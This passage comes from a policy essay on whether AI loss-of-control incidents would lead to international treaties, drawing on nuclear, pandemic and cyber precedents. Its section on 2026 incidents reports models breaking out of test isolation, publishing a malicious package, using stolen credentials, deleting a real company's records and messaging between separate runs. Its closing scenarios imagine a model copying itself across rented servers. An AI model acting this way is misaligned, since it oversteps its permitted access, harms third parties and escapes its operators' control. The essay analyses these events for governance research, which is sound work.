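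The notification convention took effect in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including four international organisations. The strongest agreement between states on reporting nuclear accidents is therefore a treaty, while in cyber security it is still a set of voluntary norms.

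### Slower and looser rules on reactor safety

Governments took eight years to agree on binding duties for the safety of the reactors themselves. They adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in June 1994, and in its preamble they reaffirmed that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. The convention applies only to civil power plants on land, so military reactors are exempt.

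Each party must have a regulator, take "appropriate steps" on matters such as design and emergency planning, and submit reports that the other parties review at regular meetings. The convention provides for no international inspections or penalties. A state that cannot make an old plant safe should shut it down as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date. Ukraine ran the last reactor at Chernobyl until December 2000, four years after the convention took effect.

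This still limits the dangerous activity, but only weakly, and states have been unwilling to tighten the limit. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring new plants to be designed to prevent large, lasting contamination and owners of old plants to work towards the same standard. The parties failed to agree on it in February 2015 and issued a non-binding declaration instead. Rebuilding old reactors is much more expensive than reporting an accident, which probably explains much of the difference between the outcomes in 1986 and 2015.

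### SARS and the International Health Regulations

SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and nearly 800 people died before health authorities contained the disease in July. International rules at the time required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS.

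WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, 26 months after the SARS alert, and the regulations took effect in June 2007. The members had already asked for a revision in 1995, and SARS accelerated the work.

A government must now assess unusual outbreaks of any disease and notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that one may be an international emergency. WHO can also ask about rumours and press reports, and the government must reply, which is useful when a government would prefer to keep quiet. States must also build up their capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks.

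The regulations do restrict how states react to an outbreak. A government that imposes tougher travel or trade restrictions than WHO recommends must have a health justification. But the regulations do not restrict activities that might start an outbreak, such as selling live wild animals. The rule on travel and trade restrictions is also hard to enforce. Many governments closed their borders in 2020 against WHO's advice, and the regulations contain no penalty for doing so.

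WHO's constitution made the regulations easier to bring into force than an ordinary treaty. Once the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts regulations, they bind every member that does not opt out by a deadline. Parliaments do not have to ratify them first unless national law requires it. The UN bodies that deal with cyber security have no comparable power.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

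WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members decided to negotiate a new agreement in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. The United States had stopped taking part that year because it was leaving WHO. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) reports that Slovakia unexpectedly demanded a committee vote, and the committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions.

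As of early December 2026, the Pandemic Agreement binds no state. It needs 60 ratifications and has none, because states cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. The annex was due in May 2026, but the Assembly extended the talks by a year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). By November, nine rounds of negotiation since July 2025 had produced no deal, although participants spoke of considerable progress (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). More rounds will follow from January to March, and the target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

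All countries want to stop a pandemic, but they disagree about what they should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data, and about who should get scarce vaccines first. The main text already contains part of the bargain ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce them, and would donate at least half of that share. African governments also want companies to sign a contract before they get the pathogen or its genetic data. Algeria, speaking for them, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

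Even once in force, the agreement would place few limits on risky activities. Under Article 4, governments would have to plan for preventing animal diseases from reaching people and for managing laboratory risks. But they could take national circumstances into account, and the duty would be "subject to the availability of resources". Under Article 22, WHO would gain no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. The body that reviews compliance would have to be "non-punitive".

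In its resolution, the Assembly urged states to follow the relevant provisions "on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic begins before the agreement takes effect (WHO, 2025). Until then, the agreement has about as much legal force as the eleven cyber norms. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in 2024 partly in response to COVID-19, took effect for most members in September 2025 under the opt-out rule.

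### Five conditions compared

| Condition | Chernobyl | SARS | COVID-19 | Worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Deaths, evacuations and fallout across Europe | Nearly 800 deaths | Millions of deaths | Large losses and disrupted hospitals, but few if any confirmed deaths |
| Known source | Yes, within days | Country known within months | First outbreak known, origin disputed | Usually unknown at first and often disputed later |
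| Shared interest in stopping it | Strong | Strong | Strong for the disease, weaker for sharing vaccines | Strong for criminals' worms, weak for states' own |
| Military value | None in an accident, some in the reactor type | Little | Little | High |
| Existing agency | IAEA | WHO | WHO | UN forums for diplomats, without a technical agency |
| Time to text, and result | 5 months for duties to report and respond to requests; 8 years for loose safety duties | 26 months for duties to report and prepare | More than 5 years, and not in force | No treaty limiting states' own use |

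The speed of agreement seems to have depended more on how much work diplomats had done beforehand than on how much harm the crisis caused. In 1986 they could build on the IAEA's guidelines, and after SARS on a revision that was already under way. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, but the Pandemic Agreement took longer and still binds no country. Much of what it covered was new, including promises that would cost companies money.

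Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement while they still disagreed about where the virus came from, so knowing the source was not essential either. A health ministry can report an outbreak without blaming anyone, but a ban on states releasing worms would depend much more on identifying who released them.

An existing agency probably makes a binding agreement easier to reach, especially one like WHO that can bind its members unless they opt out. But the lack of such an agency can hardly explain why there is no cyber treaty. States have created a series of UN forums on the subject since 2004, and could have set up an agency if they had agreed on what it should do.

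Military value fits the record better as an explanation. The strongest evidence is in the notification convention, where the same negotiators, responding to the same accident through the same agency, required states to report reactor accidents but left the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary. The 1994 convention likewise exempted military reactors. The link is not perfect, because *The Chernobyl Accident* notes that graphite reactors, the type at Chernobyl, are useful for making weapons-grade plutonium. But the 1986 conventions did not require states to give up such reactors.

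At the time of both Chernobyl and NotPetya, states already had a voluntary text that was a year or two old. After Chernobyl, they turned the guidelines into treaties within five months. NotPetya struck days after the fifth expert group's final session ended without a report, and the next reports states agreed on, in 2021, kept the norms voluntary. Chernobyl was an accident the Soviet Union did not want to repeat, and Gorbachev could support new rules without giving up a useful weapon. Western governments regarded NotPetya as a deliberate Russian attack, which Russia denied, and neither side wanted to give up its own cyber tools.

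States could still copy the 1986 conventions and accept a duty to warn one another about worms. They would not have to give up any tools, but a government whose own worm had escaped would have to admit it. The Soviet Union only had to admit to an accident at home, whereas this government might be admitting to an illegal attack and exposing itself to countermeasures. A duty limited to worms released by criminals would avoid this problem, but governments often don't know in the first few days who released a worm.

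### What a few chosen cases can show

These cases can suggest, but not prove, which conditions matter. This section includes Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19 because agreements followed them, and a fair test would also include crises that produced no agreement. Even if each of the five conditions were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table covers at most four. Several entries are also judgements, and it is easy to rate a shared interest as "strong" once a treaty exists.

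Other nuclear accidents show how much the choice matters. Three Mile Island had a partial meltdown in 1979. The source was obvious and the IAEA already existed, but no treaty followed, perhaps because hardly any radiation reached other countries. Fukushima met most of the conditions about as well as Chernobyl did, but the parties still rejected a binding amendment.

One Cold War treaty also suggests that military value is not an absolute barrier to agreement. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban limited their own military activity, but they could still test underground and could detect most forbidden tests from a distance. A similar agreement on worms might ban those that spread at random and let states keep their more precise tools,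 but a breach would be harder to trace to its author than a nuclear test.

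## What the record predicts for AI systems that escape control

In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot promptly stop it. Such a system could copy itself across borders like a worm, but it would probably escape by accident, as radiation did at Chernobyl. If governments reacted as they did to worms, they would improve their defences, exchange contact points and agree on voluntary norms, but they would not limit the AI systems they develop themselves.

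### Predictions that events could refute

The forecast needs a starting point and a deadline, or no event could refute it. A suitable starting point is an incident that harms people or organisations in several countries and takes the operators more than a day to stop. Five years is a fair deadline, because the Chernobyl conventions took five months and the health rules after SARS took 26 months.

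| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Companies, security agencies and response teams strengthen technical defences before states agree on anything new | Rival states agree on a common rule before developers and defenders have made major changes |
| States then agree on contact points and voluntary norms for such incidents, perhaps including one that protects responders | Five years pass without either, or states go straight to a treaty |
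| States leave their own AI development unrestricted | A treaty in force among rivals, including the United States and China, forbids or caps some kinds of AI development by the parties themselves |

The prediction about technical defences is the safest. Engineers can disconnect a server in minutes, while diplomats need weeks to arrange a meeting, so almost any theory of international politics would predict the technical response to come first. The prediction about states' own development is riskier, though a sceptic could reach it without studying worms, since states rarely agree to give up a technology they value.

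A binding duty to report incidents would not refute that last prediction, because a state could report every escape and go on building. National laws, export controls and pacts among allies would not refute it either. A treaty that limited private companies but exempted armed forces, much as the cybercrime conventions do, is harder to classify. But private companies build the most capable AI systems, so a cap on American and Chinese companies would restrain most of the leading work. Such a cap should count as a refutation unless governments could hire the same companies to exceed it for them.

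### The incidents of 2026

By the end of July 2026, two leading American developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced when, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. The models reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called the episode the most severe of its kind to date, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

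Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth later. In each case, the company was running a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

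A model put harmful code on strangers' computers through the PyPI package, and no one chose the victims. The package was not a worm, because it did not copy itself from the machines that installed it to others.

These incidents were close to losses of control but did not clearly qualify. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic's staff did not try to stop the models because they did not know anything was wrong. They found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth only after noticing that this search had missed some. A later search covered roughly 481 million. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. One model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

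In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, including one in which models used an internal software repository as a message board between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to the US government.

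None of these incidents caused the lasting international harm on which the predictions depend. They can show how companies and governments begin to respond, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do after a disaster.

### How companies and governments responded

The developers changed their own systems first. Anthropic isolated its test environments, added monitoring and set conditions for outside partners. It also gave METR, an independent research organisation, access to staff and transcripts for an investigation of at least eight weeks. After the October report, it cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

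OpenAI also slowed its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it stopped training its most advanced models for a time and held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

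OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers containment during research, monitoring of internal use and safeguards for released models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). That would help in the early minutes of an escape, but it would not stop a copy already running on a server OpenAI doesn't control.

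Fried and Sabin write that many security experts argue basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen accepted part of this criticism but added that the models had advanced faster than the company expected. Governments saw early worms in much the same way as these experts see the incidents. If ministers conclude that better network settings would have prevented the escapes of 2026, they will feel little pressure to negotiate.

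The October disclosures also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Because the directive is addressed to companies, it does not limit the government's own use of AI.

The clearest response between states came on 25 and 26 September, when the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents after a summit in Washington. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China refers to "AI incidents", while the White House refers to "SI incidents" because Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence".

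The channel fits the prediction about contact points, and it has the same main purpose as the UN's cyber directory. But neither government linked it to the events at OpenAI and Anthropic in its quoted statement. At the same summit, the two countries also agreed to strengthen military crisis communications, so they may have wanted better hotlines in general. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced the plan before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

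### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker one, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

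- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Measures such as reporting and outside checks followed earlier crises. The guardrail on intervention could go further. It would limit development if governments agreed that nobody may run a system that people cannot reliably stop, and defined a test for this. Under the current wording, a developer could comply by asserting that it is in control.

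Burnham did not say whether the compact would be binding. The G20 usually works through political declarations, and its existing AI principles create no legal duties. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which fits the pattern of strengthening technical response first.

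Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the United States and China to join. Without them, a Manchester treaty could bind dozens of states but fail to cover most of the strongest models.

### Who would count as a responder

None of Burnham's four guardrails would protect the people who respond to an AI incident. States could easily add one that does by copying the UN norm on response teams, but that norm covers only a state's "authorized" teams, so the copy would miss many responders. In 2026, the developers' own staff, the companies whose systems the models had entered, and METR did much of the work.

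A useful norm would therefore have to cover private investigators, or governments would have to authorise them in advance. It would also need to prevent misuse, because a spy could use the role of investigator to read a developer's confidential records and study its unreleased models. A government that suspected this would refuse access just when it needed help. These problems make the prediction that states will protect AI responders the least certain part of the forecast, even though such a norm would require little of them.

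### What states have already agreed about AI

The sequence for AI does not exactly match the one for worms, where technical institutions came decades before UN norms. General principles came first for AI, and states had written many of them before the incidents of 2026, so only a norm aimed at loss of control would show that governments had responded to an incident.

| Instrument | Participants | Legal status | Binding limits on states' own AI development |
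|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | 193 countries | Voluntary | None |
| G20 AI principles, 2019 | G20 members | Voluntary | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | 18 countries and the EU had signed | No ratifications as of March 2026 | None in force; the text excludes national defence |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | EU members | Binding | Some on civilian uses, none on military ones |
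| US–China incident channel, 2026 | 2 | Political agreement | None |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the closest thing to an international AI treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that none had ratified it by March 2026. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Even then, it would mainly protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a party could comply with it while training a military model that nobody knew how to contain.

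The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 provided for a scientific panel on AI and for policy dialogues. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026), a legal scholar's review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, reports that the panel first met in July 2026. The panel could help governments agree on how likely a loss of control is, but neither it nor the dialogues can impose duties on a state. Chesterman, who worked on the UN advisory report that preceded the compact, writes that governments had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious.

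The most that states have agreed to on AI is a set of voluntary principles, as in cyber security. Chesterman's survey finds the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding". Natorski's survey, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes the commitments as soft law, using evidence up to mid-2025. Natorski argues that companies and campaigners take part in international talks on AI, but that states still set the agenda, negotiate and decide how to carry out the results. Chesterman puts more weight on the companies, which decide what to build, how fast and when to release it. The two views are compatible, because governments don't need the companies' consent to write a treaty but would struggle to define its limits without drawing on what the companies know.

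Autonomous weapons offer a closer precedent than general AI ethics. Since 2017 a group of government experts, working under a treaty on conventional weapons, has met every year to discuss them. Progress has been "halting, at best", Chesterman writes, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is and what counts as meaningful human control. States that are more able to deploy such weapons have also tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. These talks about AI have followed much the same course as the cyber talks.

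### Where the comparison with worms may fail

A state that releases a worm can protect many of its own computers by installing the right update beforehand. A developer that loses control of an AI system may be its first victim, as OpenAI was when its models compromised its research infrastructure. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent AI escapes that they did not have to prevent worms.

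How much restraint this produces depends on what governments expect to lose. Suppose a government gains $G$ by continuing to develop a system, and believes there is a probability $q$ that the system escapes and does damage $D$ at home. It has a selfish reason to stop only if $qD > G$. Two governments facing the same danger may disagree about $q$. At the time of the September summit, Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A government can also reduce $q$ by improving containment and keep developing the system. OpenAI did roughly this when it paused, strengthened its containment and resumed training.

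Verification may be easier for AI than for worms. A programmer can write a worm on a laptop, but training a leading model takes many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Chesterman observes that a small number of companies in a few countries control the main bottlenecks, including computing power and model development. Inspectors could count chips, compare electricity use with declared activity and check records of large training runs. American export controls show that a government can restrict who gets advanced chips.

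But counting chips does not show whether they are being used to train a model or serve customers. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so a fixed cap would gradually allow more dangerous models. And a limit on training would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic reported, because they happened during tests. Inspectors would have to examine test environments too, where they might see a rival's most valuable secrets.

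States would want to keep their own tools even if inspection were perfect, and in this respect AI looks harder to restrict than worms. Armed forces want it for intelligence, planning and weapons. Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic clashed publicly because the company's chief executive had asked that Claude not make lethal decisions or carry out domestic mass surveillance. AI also has enormous commercial value, which worms never had. Chesterman notes that large parts of the economy now depend on the success of the companies developing it. Finance ministries as well as armed forces would therefore resist a treaty that slowed development.

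The damage may also last longer. An update closes the flaw a worm uses, but no comparable update exists for a model that behaves badly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models still did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic cautions that simulated results may not carry over to real life. Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

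Ministers could not forget about an escaped AI system after a week if engineers were unable to stop it. This is the best reason to expect that an escape would lead to a treaty when worm outbreaks did not. Still, COVID-19 dominated politics for years, and the pandemic treaty that followed is not yet in force.

Open-weight models weaken several of these differences. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that its training produces, can run the model without the developer's permission. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement of OpenAI's policy, Lehane (2026) expects open models to move increasingly close to the current frontier and become widely available. If a runaway system came from such a model, its developer could not switch it off, and investigators might never learn who had started it, which would make attribution as hard as it is for worms. A treaty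 covering a handful of companies would also leave out a growing share of capable systems, unless it restricted the publication of weights. Lehane opposes turning safety rules for frontier models into a policy on open weights, and many countries that rely on free models would probably object as well.

### The best case for a treaty

One argument for expecting an AI treaty is that past crises have produced new international institutions. In Chesterman's view, "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that states can also act quickly against a technology that companies profit from. On this view, the absence of an AI treaty proves little, because the crisis has not yet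 happened.

AI companies are also asking for limits, which the builders of state worms never did. Lehane wants governments to develop compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of frontier development. In its policy paper on governance, OpenAI asks governments to help with monitoring and to encourage international collaboration on the pace of development. Governments ignored Microsoft's proposal for a digital Geneva Convention, but Microsoft did not control the weapons it wanted to restrict. AI developers, by contrast, could open their own data centres to inspectors and show that the checks work.

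Corporate support for regulation may shrink once specific rules are drafted. Chesterman writes that technology companies have accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. OpenAI has since backed some specific bills, including four in California in September. The four bills cover independent assessors, auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene synthesis, and none limits what a company may train.

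The most persuasive argument for a treaty is that a system nobody can control is a poor weapon, and the ban on biological weapons shows that states can agree to give up arms they see little use for. They might also agree never to run a system that can copy itself outside its assigned computers, or one that improves itself without supervision, because they would lose only the AI that frightens them and keep the AI they find useful. Chesterman regards the lack of red lines on uncontrollable AI as the main gap in global governance, and Maas finds that bans on particular harms have worked better than bans on techniques.

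The argument depends on whether governments can separate dangerous systems from useful ones. Skill at hacking, persistence on long tasks and the ability to do AI research make a model valuable but also harder to contain. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason. The company's head of safety systems said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If researchers could measure controllability separately from capability, a narrow treaty would become much more likely. At present, each government can claim that its own systems are under control and its rival's are not.

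Starting with voluntary norms does not guarantee that stronger commitments will follow. The UN's cyber norms began in 2015 as commitments that covered many states but required little of them, and they are still voluntary eleven years later. Others would defend this approach by pointing to human rights rules, which Chesterman notes developed partly because states deliberately began the same way.

### One escape, contained in four days

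In a hypothetical case, a company in State A is testing an unreleased model when a configuration error connects it to the internet. The model has been instructed to break into a practice network but cannot find it. It rents servers in six countries, using stolen credentials to pay, copies its weights to them and keeps searching for the practice network. By the time anyone notices, 40 copies are running.

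If each copy starts $b$ new copies a day and defenders shut copies down at a rate of $c$ a day, the number running after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = 40e^{(b-c)t}.$$

Suppose each copy starts another every two days ($b = 0.5$) and survives for 16 hours on average ($c = 1.5$). The number of copies then falls below one in just under four days.

The company calls the cloud providers on the first morning, and they pass what they know to national response teams. State A uses its hotline to tell State B, a rival, that the intrusions in B's networks are an accident. B is suspicious but finds copies of the same system on servers in A, which makes the explanation credible. Two hospital groups have lost a day's appointments, and a bank has had to rebuild its payment system.

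All three predictions hold in this scenario. Within a month, developers tighten their test environments and cloud companies begin checking for copies of known models. Within two years, states agree on a voluntary norm to report such escapes promptly, and perhaps on another not to interfere with the responders. Several governments propose a treaty on AI development, but A and B reply that existing measures stopped the outbreak, and most ministers have turned to other issues.

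The most likely surprise would be a short treaty requiring states to notify one another. It would fit the accident well, because A has already admitted what happened and lost nothing by doing so. But it would not limit what A and B could train.

### The same escape, with lasting harm

This time the copies keep finding new flaws in the software of the data centres they reach. Defenders still shut each one down after 16 hours on average, but $b$ has risen to 1.6, so new copies appear slightly faster than old ones disappear. The 40 copies become about 660 in four weeks. Growth then slows as suitable servers run short, since a model of this size needs expensive chips. The remaining copies survive in poorly run data centres, some in countries without a response team, and spread again whenever defenders relax. Electricity and payment systems fail on and off for eighteen months, and hundreds of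 patients die when hospitals lose power or records, with A suffering as badly as anyone.

The first responses are the same as before, but they don't end the crisis. Leaders call for a convention within weeks. A binding duty to report escapes, help victims and disconnect infected servers on request could follow within a year or two, especially if officials already had a draft. Governments would have strong reasons to accept it and would give up very little. States would also adopt a voluntary norm protecting responders almost immediately, because they could all see the responders keeping hospitals open.

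A limit on development would remain much harder. A's security agencies would argue that only a stronger model can find the copies and repair software quickly enough. OpenAI already makes a milder version of this argument when it urges governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands before attackers catch up. B would see A training a more powerful system during a disaster A had caused, and would start training its own. The crisis might therefore increase demand for the technology that caused it, whereas Chernobyl did not increase demand for badly designed reactors.

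This version could still break the pattern. Each government would have seen its own hospitals fail, and neither could call the danger hypothetical or leave it to the engineers. The chance of a binding cap on development within five years might be about one in five, compared with perhaps one in fifty after the contained escape. These figures are rough judgements, and someone who thinks inspectors could reliably check data centres would have reason to put the first one higher.

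If A and B did negotiate a cap, they would probably begin with private companies, whose data centres are easier to inspect and whose mistake started the outbreak. The armed forces would ask for an exemption like those in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. The prediction would be completely wrong if both governments refused that exemption and let foreign inspectors into military data centres.
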